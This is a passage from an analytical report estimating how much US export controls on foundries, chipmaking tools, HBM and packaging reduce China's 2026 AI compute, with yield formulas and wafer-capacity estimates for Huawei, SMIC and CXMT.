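It may seem that better dies can't help while memory is the binding stage. They can't increase the number of chips, but they can make each chip faster:

total compute = number of chips × compute per chip

HBM supply limits only how many chips Huawei can make, so better dies from TSMC would give it more compute from the same HBM. Suppose Huawei has 1 million HBM stacks. The 950DT uses four, so at a packaging yield of 80% Huawei gets 200,000 working chips, worth 100,000 H100e. If TSMC made the dies at the 910C's size, the same number of chips would be worth about 170,000 H100e. If TSMC also made them twice as dense, and performance rose in proportion, they would be worth about 330,000 H100e.

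Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, and expects the ratio to reach 9 in 2028. Nvidia's designs would probably be better even if both companies used TSMC, so this gap does not measure the loss caused by the ban.

The same method gives a rough estimate of the loss for 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both kinds, worth 0.54 million H100e. If their dies were as large as the 910C's, they would provide about 0.35 million H100e more. If they also had twice the density, the total gain would be about 1.2 million H100e, more than Huawei's forecast output for the year. The smaller figure is safer, because even Nvidia is only now moving to N3P, and TSMC cannot meet demand for its most advanced processes.

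The extra compute would help more with prefill than with generating answers. Larger logic dies don't add memory bandwidth, so a 950DT generating answers would hardly speed up. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips already have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's 2026 mix. But about 70% of the forecast 950s are 950PRs, which are meant for prefill and would benefit a lot.

The best objection to this estimate is that Huawei could put more silicon in each package without TSMC. If SMIC has dies to spare, Huawei could use four where it now uses two. It may have held back because a bigger package is harder to assemble and cool, or because SMIC's dies are less plentiful than they appear. Epoch AI warns that more logic in each chip could make SMIC's wafer output the bottleneck. Part of the loss therefore comes from Huawei's own design choices, though it made them while relying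 on a weaker foundry.

Huawei plans to add silicon. It says the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will have four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only 20%, so larger dies, more dies or better design would have to provide the remaining gain of more than threefold. Even then, the 970 would only come close to Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in density through 2030.

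Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its Ascend line from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors, which are much easier to stack. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone dies work, so about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect rate, only about 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a much denser process.

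### How other Chinese designers kept using foreign foundries

The 2020 ban did not cover other Chinese designers, who could still order chips from TSMC or Samsung if the chips fell below the American performance limits. The foundry often had to take the designer's word for a chip's performance. Since the foundry rule of January 2025, foundries have had to clear each advanced logic chip by one of three routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented these as extra due diligence, but CSIS described the result as a white list that would probably keep Chinese AI firms from making restricted chips at TSMC, even through shell companies.

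Two of the routes limited the number of transistors in the finished package. The basic limit was 30 billion. For packages without HBM, it was to rise to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. At N+3's full density, the Ascend 950's two dies would hold about 90 billion transistors. A chip with 30 billion transistors and the same compute per transistor would provide only about 0.17 H100e, so the rule let Chinese designers have small AI chips made abroad but nothing close to a current Ascend.

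The rule seems to have stopped large orders, though the publicity about Sophgo could explain the change just as well. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had 2.9 million TSMC dies in April 2025 and gave almost the same number in September, so they apparently saw no new flow of Ascend dies. They also heard a rumor that another firm was still passing TSMC wafers to Huawei, but could not verify it.

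### What the November 2026 rule changed

The November rule's foundry terms are a big change for Chinese designers, though BIS (2026) announced the rule as a measure against remote access to American chips and did not mention foundries in its press release. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a Korean electronics newspaper, explains the terms most clearly.

| Route for clearing a chip | What it required under the January 2025 rule | Open to designers headquartered in China since 19 November 2026? |
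|---|---|---|
| Designer's status | BIS has approved the designer or treats it as authorized | Yes, if the designer qualifies |
| Foundry's own check | The foundry confirms the chip is within the limits and packages it outside China and Macau | No |
| Approved packager's check | A packaging company on BIS's list confirms the transistor count | No |

A designer can no longer use either kind of check if it or its ultimate parent company is in China, another country of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Otherwise, Chinese owners could set up front companies in Southeast Asia, split a design into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit, and have foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make them. Small designers without approved status had relied on these checks most. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide to count transistors, six of them Korean.

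The remaining route requires much more disclosure. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the designer must give the foundry information about its customers, including a vetting form for end users, and the foundry passes it to BIS. An April 2026 rule in the Federal Register moved the deadline to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026, after which BIS may treat an applicant as authorized for 180 days. Few Chinese AI chip designers seem likely to qualify, and those without approved status need a license for each restricted order.

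Samsung and TSMC immediately told Chinese customers they would hold some shipments until the United States granted licenses, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 박 (2026) in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. The newspaper named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung had not held back everything it makes for them, and the amount it was holding back is unconfirmed. TSMC paused restricted orders at 16 nanometers or below. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, notes that this range includes decade-old processes used for phones, televisions and cars.

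No one has published an estimate of how many AI chips the rule affects, but the earlier counts suggest an upper limit. Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 cards in 2025, and Samsung may have made only some of their dies. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese designers' compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the other designers together would produce about 0.2 million H100e in 2026. Even if TSMC and Samsung made all of those chips, the rule could not reduce China's supply by much more than that in a year at current volumes. The rule came too late to change 2026 output meaningfully.

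The effect on phones could eventually matter more for AI. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license ordinary phone chips, but that delays could seriously disrupt production. If the delays last, phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi may turn from TSMC to SMIC and compete with Huawei for SMIC's advanced wafers. That would use up some of the spare logic capacity Huawei is counting on once its memory supply improves, though it would not reduce Ascend output while memory is the limit.

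## How much have restrictions on chipmaking tools cost?

China probably forgoes around 0.4 million H100e in 2026 because of restrictions on chipmaking tools, though the true figure could be close to zero or as high as 0.8 million. Most of the loss comes from low yields at SMIC, which pushed Huawei toward smaller logic dies. The rest comes from CXMT making less HBM than it might with better machines. These figures are calculated from published inputs because two of the most detailed accounts do not quantify the loss. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that SMIC is worse off than it would be with free access to tools, but he did not estimate how many wafers or chips it has lost. Patel and colleagues forecast SMIC's capacity only with the controls in force.

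The last two chapters have already counted much of this lost compute. If Huawei could buy logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, it would matter far less which machines SMIC and CXMT own.

### Which tools can China still buy?

A chip factory, or fab, needs lithography machines to print the circuit pattern, etching machines to carve it into the wafer, deposition machines to add thin films, and metrology machines to measure the result. Five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80% to 85% of the world market, according to McGuire.

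The first US restrictions targeted individual companies and machines. In 2018 the United States put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, a list of foreign firms that need a license to receive American goods. In 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. It added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that the listing covered only items uniquely needed for chips at 10 nanometers and below. The rules issued since October 2022 are much broader, and McGuire's testimony describes what they still allow.

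| Item | Restricted | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | All of China | Nothing |
| Immersion lithography | Some models, for all of China | Other models, including some that can print 7-nanometer chips |
| Etching, deposition and metrology | Advanced models, for all of China; every American model, for advanced fabs | Less advanced models for ordinary fabs; many Dutch and Japanese ones even for advanced fabs |
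| Servicing | American engineers, at advanced fabs | Dutch and Japanese engineers |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | American parts, for most toolmakers | Most Dutch and Japanese parts |

Immersion lithography machines are the most important gap in the restrictions. They shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water, and SMIC uses them to print its most advanced chips. Patel and colleagues point out that one permitted ASML model, the NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometer logic chips, and that ASML can sell it even to certain SMIC sites. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, or 70% of the company's worldwide total. It had bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

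A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party puts China's 2024 spending with the big foreign toolmakers at $38 billion. China bought some of this equipment because it feared future controls, so for now the controls may even have increased the number of immersion machines in the country. Not all of them are in use. In July 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS takes this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed.

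The allies' slower pace has helped China too. When Washington adds a tool to its list, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or never, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese firms use the interval to order years' worth of equipment. BIS can apply its rules to foreign-made tools, but it exempts 33 allied countries. McGuire cites a congressional finding that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply. Their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

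Servicing may matter as much as new sales. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its immersion machines running without ASML's engineers, who still work inside SMIC and Huawei fabs. He may be overstating this dependence, since the House committee cites a Financial Times report that Chinese fabs have used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to sustain 7-nanometer production. A servicing ban would still hurt Chinese fabs, but they have begun to prepare for one.

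Congress is considering such a ban in the MATCH Act. The bill would cover immersion machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The bill was still a proposal in late November.

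Another gap concerns subsidiaries. McGuire lists fabs that belong to Huawei or SMIC but are not on the Entity List themselves, some across the street from fabs that are. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in 2025 to cover affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

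### How a missing machine becomes fewer good dies

An EUV machine can print very fine lines in one exposure, while a fab without EUV has to print some of the lines with an immersion machine, etch them, and then print more lines in the gaps. Suppose a chip has 20 very fine layers, and each takes one exposure with EUV or four with an immersion machine. Without EUV, those layers need 80 exposures per wafer instead of 20, with extra etching and deposition in between. At 100,000 exposures a month, an EUV machine could print these layers on 5,000 wafers, and an immersion machine on only 1,250. The extra steps also take time, which may be one reason SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend.

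More steps also mean more defects, because each one can leave a particle or a misaligned line. The usual formula for the share of dies that escape is:

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

Defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter, and e is about 2.718. Multiplying defect density by die area gives the average number of fatal defects per die. If these defects fall at random, the formula gives the probability that a die has none.

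If 70% of SMIC's phone processors work and each measures 137 square millimeters, the defect density is 0.26 per square centimeter, since e^(−0.26 × 1.37) is 0.70. At that density, a die of 800 square millimeters would have about 2.1 defects on average, and only 12% of such dies would have none. The 70% is an assumption, so the next table also shows results for half and a quarter of that defect density.

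| Die | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | At 0.13 | At 0.065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (phone processor) | 70% | 84% | 91% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 59% | 77% |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C) | 18% | 42% | 65% |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 35% | 59% |

Doubling the defect density squares the fraction of dies that work, so yield falls much more for large dies than for small ones. If the density rises from 0.13 to 0.26, a fab loses about a sixth of its good phone processors but nearly three-fifths of its good 910C dies. A ban on tools therefore reduces AI chip output much more than phone processor output, even when both come from the same production line.

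The formula also explains why Huawei gave the Ascend 950 two dies of 400 square millimeters instead of one of 800. A fab can test dies before packaging and discard the bad ones. At 0.26 defects per square centimeter, 35% of the smaller dies are usable, compared with only 12% of the larger ones.

Real yields of large dies are usually somewhat better than the formula implies. Defects tend to cluster, so a few dies have several while others have none. Designers can also disable a faulty calculating unit and sell the die as a slower product.

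Published yields for SMIC are scarce. Patel and colleagues call its 7-nanometer yields "poor" and attribute this to inexperience, the export controls and the size of the Ascend die, but they don't give a percentage or estimate how much each factor contributes. Grunewald's three yield reports imply a 43% yield for a 666-square-millimeter die, which corresponds to about 0.13 defects per square centimeter, the middle column of the table.

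### How many advanced wafers does China make?

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February Nikkei report that all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month. Nikkei's sources said the country aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years.

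A third estimate, from the bank UBS, is too ambiguous to settle the matter. Shilov, in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, takes it to mean that China could start 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 at 22 or 28 nanometers and below, so its capacity at 7 nanometers would be much smaller. But the UBS note he quotes refers to "capacity expansion", so the figure may be the capacity China added that year. That reading would fit better with the note's other figure, a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2027.

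The 20,000 and 45,000 figures may differ partly because one is based on installed machines and the other on finished wafers. The lower figure looks like the safer estimate of actual production in early 2026, partly because Chinese firms were slow to install the tools they bought.

Yield, installation and the other restricted tools probably limit SMIC more than the number of lithography machines does. Suppose an immersion machine makes about 100,000 exposures a month and a 7-nanometer wafer needs about 40 of them. Each machine could then process 2,500 wafers a month, and 60,000 wafers a month would take 24 machines, about a quarter of what China bought in 2024 alone. Many of those machines went to ordinary fabs and memory makers, but China seems to have enough even if the estimate is off by a factor of two.

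Huawei's own fabs could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, according to reporting cited by Patel and colleagues. They say Huawei has bought over $9 billion of tools for these fabs and for reverse engineering, going from almost no purchases in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024. There is little sign of that output so far. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7-nanometer-class foundry, though a fab that works only for Huawei might not count as a foundry.

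A further source may be Huali, a Shanghai chipmaker that is preparing a 7-nanometer line, according to a Reuters report that the House committee cites. Its fab was not on the Entity List, and the committee worries that it may have all its tools before any government acts. (The same committee report asserts that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume, which is hard to square with its own account of 7-nanometer phone and AI chips.)

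### Does Huawei have enough wafers?

Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need about 2.7 million logic dies at a packaging yield of 80%. SMIC also has to supply at least 600,000 dies for the 910C. The table shows how many wafers those dies require, and how many they would require if Huawei had kept the 950's dies as large as the 910C's.

| Defects per cm² | Wafers a month for Huawei's 2026 chips | If the 950 had 665 mm² dies |
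|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | About 4,000 | About 8,000 |
| 0.26 | About 8,000 | About 19,000 |

Even at the worse defect density, Huawei's actual chips need less than half of the lowest estimate of China's advanced capacity, which supports the view that logic dies do not limit the number of Ascends. Patel and colleagues go further, writing that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month. They probably meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones.

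The last column helps to explain the smaller dies. With 0.26 defects and fewer than 20,000 wafers, larger dies would have taken nearly all of SMIC's output, leaving little for phones or other customers. With 0.13 defects and 45,000 wafers, SMIC would have had ample capacity for them. Huawei's decision to shrink the die suggests that it expected conditions closer to the first case, at least when it designed the chip. Yields may well have improved since.

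Chip designers other than Huawei seem to be short of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. James reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices, but that figure covers the whole company, which mostly makes older types of wafer. Huawei gets most of the advanced wafers, so it could have enough while smaller firms do not. If the shortage halves what the other designers can make, China loses about 0.2 million H100e a year. This guess is at the upper end, because those designers also need memory, which is scarce.

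### Part of the memory shortage is a tool shortage

The tool controls also apply to memory. US rules treat DRAM at 18 nanometers or below as advanced, and the December 2024 rule added machines for making HBM. CXMT therefore faces some of the same obstacles as SMIC. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's yield on HBM3E, it would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many good stacks from the same wafers.

Better machines would close only part of that gap, because CXMT also lacks SK Hynix's experience and materials. Patel and colleagues doubt that the restricted machines matter much. CXMT can bond memory dies with older, slower equipment at little extra cost, and Japanese suppliers can still sell it leading equipment for making the vertical connections through each die. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024, expecting BIS to put it on the Entity List.

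BIS still hadn't listed CXMT in November 2025, when McGuire told Congress that the omission made the controls on equipment and technical help harder to enforce. American citizens and companies already face limits on helping CXMT make advanced memory, but a listing would also let BIS block sales of ordinary American tools and parts to the company.

CXMT probably remains off the Entity List. It is challenging its place on the Pentagon's register of Chinese firms with military ties (Evertiq, *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation*, 2026), but that register does not itself stop tool sales. In November, Senator Tom Cotton called for banning CXMT from the American market (Seyfferth, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*, 2026). Neither event settles CXMT's status with the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the summary of the bureau's November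 2026 rule mentions no change to tool controls.

The effect on memory could become much larger after 2026. Patel and colleagues think well-aimed sanctions could massively slow CXMT's conversion of ordinary memory lines to HBM. At 17 good stacks per wafer, going from 5,000 to 30,000 HBM wafers a month would add about 5 million stacks a year, enough for a million Ascend 950DTs, or 0.5 million H100e. Each year of delay would deprive China of roughly that much compute, unless it could import the memory instead.

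### A path without the tool controls

Estimating the loss for 2026 requires a guess about how good SMIC would have become. According to McGuire, SMIC was two generations behind TSMC, Samsung and Intel in 2019 and is now three behind. If the gap had stayed at two, SMIC would be making 5-nanometer chips in volume with EUV machines, at better yields than it gets now.

Density would probably rise only modestly, perhaps by about the 20% expected from SMIC's next process, N+4. Better yields would matter more, because Huawei could have kept its dies large.

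The next table isolates the effect of the tool restrictions by assuming that the TSMC ban and the HBM control stay in force. It starts from the 0.54 million H100e that Epoch AI's forecast implies for Ascend 950s in 2026.

| What better tools would have changed | H100e lost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| CXMT and XMC make twice as much HBM | 0.1 million |
| The 950's dies are as large as the 910C's | 0.35 million |
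| Both | 0.55 million |
| Both, and the dies are 20% denser | 0.8 million |

The assumption that Chinese HBM would have doubled is generous, because CXMT could still buy most of the tools it needed. The best guess is therefore a loss of around 0.4 million H100e, the second row or slightly above it. If Huawei would have chosen small dies anyway, the loss could be close to zero.

This path also assumes that SMIC would have kept pace with companies that were advancing quickly. It might have done better with unlimited help from foreign toolmakers. CSIS's industry sources said that before October 2022 this help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes for Chinese customers. But SMIC was behind before the controls, and access to the best machines does not guarantee good yields.

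Tighter controls could reduce China's AI compute further. If a ban on servicing chipmaking tools idled half of a 60,000-wafer capacity, Huawei would still have several times the wafers its 2026 chips require. If capacity is below 20,000 wafers, losing half would leave barely enough for Ascends at the worse yield, and SMIC would have to turn away phone makers and other AI chip designers.

### Have the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking?

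McGuire argues that all the other controls depend on tool controls. American limits on selling AI chips work only as long as China can't make comparable chips itself, and it can't do that without foreign tools. He says a Chinese fab using only domestic tools could probably do no better than a 90-nanometer process, which dates from 2004.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* counters that the controls' main effect has been to give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy Chinese tools they previously avoided, and that any advantage for the United States may be short-lived. Domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese market has risen.

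| Year | Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% on another estimate | CSIS, *True Impact* |
| 2023 | 14% | McGuire |
| 2024 | 25% | CSIS, *Localization Drive* |
| 2025 | 35% | CSIS, *Localization Drive* |

The jump in Chinese toolmakers' market share from 2023 to 2024 may come partly from different ways of counting. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is harder to dismiss because both figures come from the same source. Chinese toolmakers almost certainly sold more in 2025, though perhaps not as much more as the shares imply, since imports may also have fallen as Chinese firms used up their stockpiles. If foreign suppliers sold $38 billion of tools in 2024 and held 75% of the market, Chinese toolmakers sold about $13 billion. For their share to reach 35% in 2025 with no growth in sales, imports would have had to fall by 38% in a year.

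It is unclear whether the controls caused the growth. Gregory Allen points out in the earlier CSIS paper that China set targets in 2015 for replacing foreign tools, including 30% of the equipment for 14- to 20-nanometer processes by 2025. He collected research spending figures for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, slowing slightly in the last two years. His data exclude Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment, which the United States never restricted.

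Allen's evidence does not rule out an effect, because fear of controls can have one before any control exists. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to removing American technology, although no significant control applied to the company. The 2022 rules may have added little to an already strong motive, while cutting Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

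Some of the evidence on the other side is weak. The later CSIS paper cites a 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022, after the controls, but BIS issued its main rules that October, when most of the year had passed. Its strongest evidence is that Chinese firms now supply 40% of the home market for etching and thin-film deposition tools, though the paper suggests that the overall gains probably come from tools for older processes.

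Market share is also a poor guide to advanced chip output, because a fab needs every kind of machine and the hardest one to replace sets the limit. Chinese firms could supply all of China's etching machines and the country would still depend on ASML for lithography. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that the gap still limits China in lithography, high-end metrology and leading-edge production. On that evidence, the controls probably sped up the adoption of easier tools, and McGuire is right about the hard ones for now.

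That would change only if China's lithography improved. The later CSIS paper reports that Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have built a prototype EUV machine, apparently with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment. A prototype is far from a machine that prints thousands of wafers a month with few defects, and ASML's chief executive has said China will need 10 to 15 years to match his company's most advanced technology. He has a commercial interest in the question, but Epoch AI also expects Chinese-made advanced lithography machines only after 2030.

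## Do limits on packaging reduce output?

Packaging probably does not limit China's output of AI chips in 2026. No published source appears to estimate the loss from packaging controls alone, but a reasonable guess is that it is close to zero this year, with an upper limit of about 0.1 million H100e. Packaging could become a limit if China's supply of HBM grows faster than its packaging capacity, or if Huawei moves to much larger packages.

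### Two kinds of assembly

The memory maker does the first assembly step, turning DRAM dies into an HBM stack. It etches holes through each die and fills them with metal to make through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers. According to Zakaria, the holes are 3 to 5 micrometers wide and less than 100 micrometers deep. The memory maker then grinds the wafer thin, cuts it into dies and bonds the dies together. Failures in this process lower HBM yield, so the estimates of the memory shortage already include them.

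In the second step, a packaging firm places the finished stacks and the logic dies on an interposer, which usually has its own vias. It then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. The industry calls this 2.5D packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS.

### Which tools can Chinese firms still buy?

Epoch AI lists the tools needed for hybrid bonding, a way of stacking dies by joining their copper pads directly, without solder. Many of these tools also make HBM and interposers. The table compares Epoch AI's entries with what BIS and others have published.

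| Step | Controlled, according to Epoch AI | Comparison with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Partly: Lam Research's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not | Agrees, because BIS exempts tools shipped from listed allied countries |
| Filling vias with metal | Yes | Probably too simple, since the same exemption covers deposition tools |
| Thinning wafers | Limited restrictions | BIS does not name grinding in its summary of the 2024 controls |
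| Cutting wafers into dies | No | BIS does not name cutting either |
| Bonding | No | Zakaria agrees for the bonding tools used in HBM |
| Checking alignment and defects | No | Uncertain, because BIS added some metrology and inspection tools |

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that exemption for allied suppliers into its December 2024 rule. The last row is harder to settle because the bureau says only that it restricted "certain" inspection tools. Epoch AI may therefore be right about the models that packaging firms use.

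Epoch AI's list leaves out software, but BIS also restricted design software for advanced packaging, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The list also does not distinguish between buyers, which matters for firms on the Entity List.

CSIS counts advanced-packaging equipment among the 2024 additions to the controls, so BIS meant to restrict packaging. But the clearest restriction is on via etching, and China has its own suppliers of etching tools. AMEC advertises a machine that etches holes as narrow as 1 micrometer, and Naura sells a similar one. Zakaria warns that Chinese toolmakers may exaggerate their specifications, but he doesn't expect vias to hold CXMT back.

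Hybrid bonding matters little to current output, because Huawei does not plan to use it to stack Ascend logic until 2030. Chinese firms are preparing for it, though. The memory maker YMTC already uses it for flash memory, and Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Besi, the leading foreign maker of tools that bond dies to wafers this way, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, but it suggests that Chinese firms have little trouble buying such equipment. The tool controls would matter more for stacks of three or more layers, which need better vias.

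### How much can Chinese firms package?

China's best-known packaging companies are JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, but a smaller firm, SJ Semiconductor, had 85% of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging, the type used for AI chips, in 2024. That share comes from consultancy figures in a broker's note, Li (2026), *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究*. SMIC and JCET set up SJ Semiconductor in 2014. JCET's total revenue was nearly eight times SJ Semiconductor's in 2024, so a packaging company's size is a poor guide to how many AI chips it can assemble. The note adds that some traditional packaging firms mostly do only the final mounting on the substrate. DIGITIMES reports that SJ Semiconductor has received orders from Huawei.

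None of these companies seems to publish how many AI chips it can package, but the number of wafers needed for interposers provides a rough check. If an interposer is about an eighth larger than the silicon on it, a 300-millimeter wafer fits about 21 interposers for the Ascend 910C or 39 for the 950DT. At a packaging yield of 80%, the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025 would have needed about 3,600 wafers a month. The 750,000 HBM chips in Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 would need about 3,000, because more of them are small.

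If Chinese firms did the packaging in 2025, their lines should therefore have enough capacity for 2026. The 950PR makes this less certain because, although it has no HBM, its two compute dies may still sit on an interposer. If they do, the total for 2026 would be about 4,500 wafers a month, a quarter more than in 2025.

SJ Semiconductor's accounts are consistent with flat demand. Its *2026年半年度报告* (2026) reports revenue of about 1.8 billion yuan from packaging several dies together in the first half of 2026, up only 2.6% on a year earlier. The same business brought in 86 million yuan in all of 2022. Growth may have slowed because Huawei ran short of HBM to package. The company offers another possible reason, a tight supply of key packaging materials, but doesn't say what caused it.

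Substrates may be one of those materials. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Flora Wang, 2026) reports that Huawei's chip design unit, Hygon, ByteDance and the large packaging firms are scrambling for them. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. A substrate shortage could limit output, as a lack of packaging machines could, but the lost output would count as an effect of the packaging controls only if those controls had caused the shortage.

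Chinese firms are adding a lot more packaging capacity, though much of it is years away. SJ Semiconductor plans to add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging, some of it for phones, and 4,000 for stacked chips. JCET's new Shanghai plant will cost $1.15 billion (Shen, 2026, *China's JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*) and is not due to start production until the second half of 2028 (TrendForce, 2026, *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion*). TrendForce counted nearly ten large packaging projects announced between May and July, worth almost 40 billion yuan, but several are for cars or ordinary memory. About 20 Chinese firms are now moving into advanced packaging (Li, 2026, *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*).

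### How much does packaging yield matter?

Suppose Huawei has 8 million HBM stacks and plenty of logic dies, enough to start 1 million Ascend 910Cs. At a packaging yield of 70% it gets 700,000 working chips, and at 80% it gets 800,000, a seventh more from the same parts. The percentage gain is the same whichever stage of production limits output, because a failed package wastes every part in it.

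CSIS's sources put the yield at 75% and Epoch AI puts it at 80%, but these estimates are too uncertain to rule out a difference of this size. If the true yield in 2026 were 70%, Epoch AI's forecast of 880,000 H100e would fall to 770,000. It would fall further if lower yields in earlier years had also used up more of the memory stockpile.

The upper limit of 0.1 million H100e comes from the same arithmetic. If better tools had raised the packaging yield from 80% to 90%, Huawei would have produced about 0.11 million more H100e in 2026. But there is little reason to think the controls cause that many failures, because Chinese firms can buy most of the bonding tools they want.

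### Is packaging a strength or a bottleneck?

Analysts appear to disagree about how much packaging limits China's AI chip output. Epoch AI calls packaging a relative strength for China, because foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Asia Times describes the sector as relatively immune to American restrictions. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) lists CoWoS packaging alongside advanced logic and HBM as technologies to which China's access "remains severely constrained". Levi Li argues in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (2026) that the bottleneck is shifting toward packaging and testing.

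Both views can be right, because China can lose access to TSMC's packaging and still package chips itself. SJ Semiconductor mass-produces interposers up to about three times the maximum size of a single die, or roughly 2,500 square millimeters. By the estimate above, the 910C needs an interposer of about that size, and the 950DT needs one little more than half as large. Chinese packaging is therefore good enough for the chips Huawei makes now.

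China's advanced packaging is still behind TSMC's, although SJ Semiconductor tells investors that it is not a generation behind the world leaders in 2.5D packaging. TSMC's packages reach 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026, and it plans to reach 14 times by 2028. TrendForce's description fits a company that wants packages of that size. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a paper from a Central European institute that studies Asia, is a better guide to China's output this year, and it identifies lithography equipment and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

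### Why has nobody published a loss?

Analysts have had little effect from packaging limits to measure while memory is scarcer than packaging. The restrictions on packaging and memory tools also overlap. If a ban on via etchers slows CXMT, the lost output would be counted as an HBM shortage, and including it under packaging too would count it twice.

Nobody seems to know how many AI packages Chinese firms can start in a year, either. Even if analysts did measure a shortage, part of it would come from the underinvestment that Ray Wang blames for China's lag.

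### When would packaging become the limit?

A rapid increase in HBM supply is the most likely reason packaging would run out before memory. If packaging did run out first, Epoch AI's forecasts would be upper bounds. The next table shows roughly how many interposer wafers Chinese packagers would need each month in four cases, calculated from published inputs.

| HBM supply | Interposer wafers a month |
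|---|---|
| Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 | 3,000 (4,500 if the 950PR needs them) |
| 13 million imported stacks a year, in 910Cs | 6,400 |
| 40 million imported stacks a year, in 910Cs | 20,000 |
| CXMT's forecast HBM capacity at the end of 2028, in 950DTs | 11,000 |

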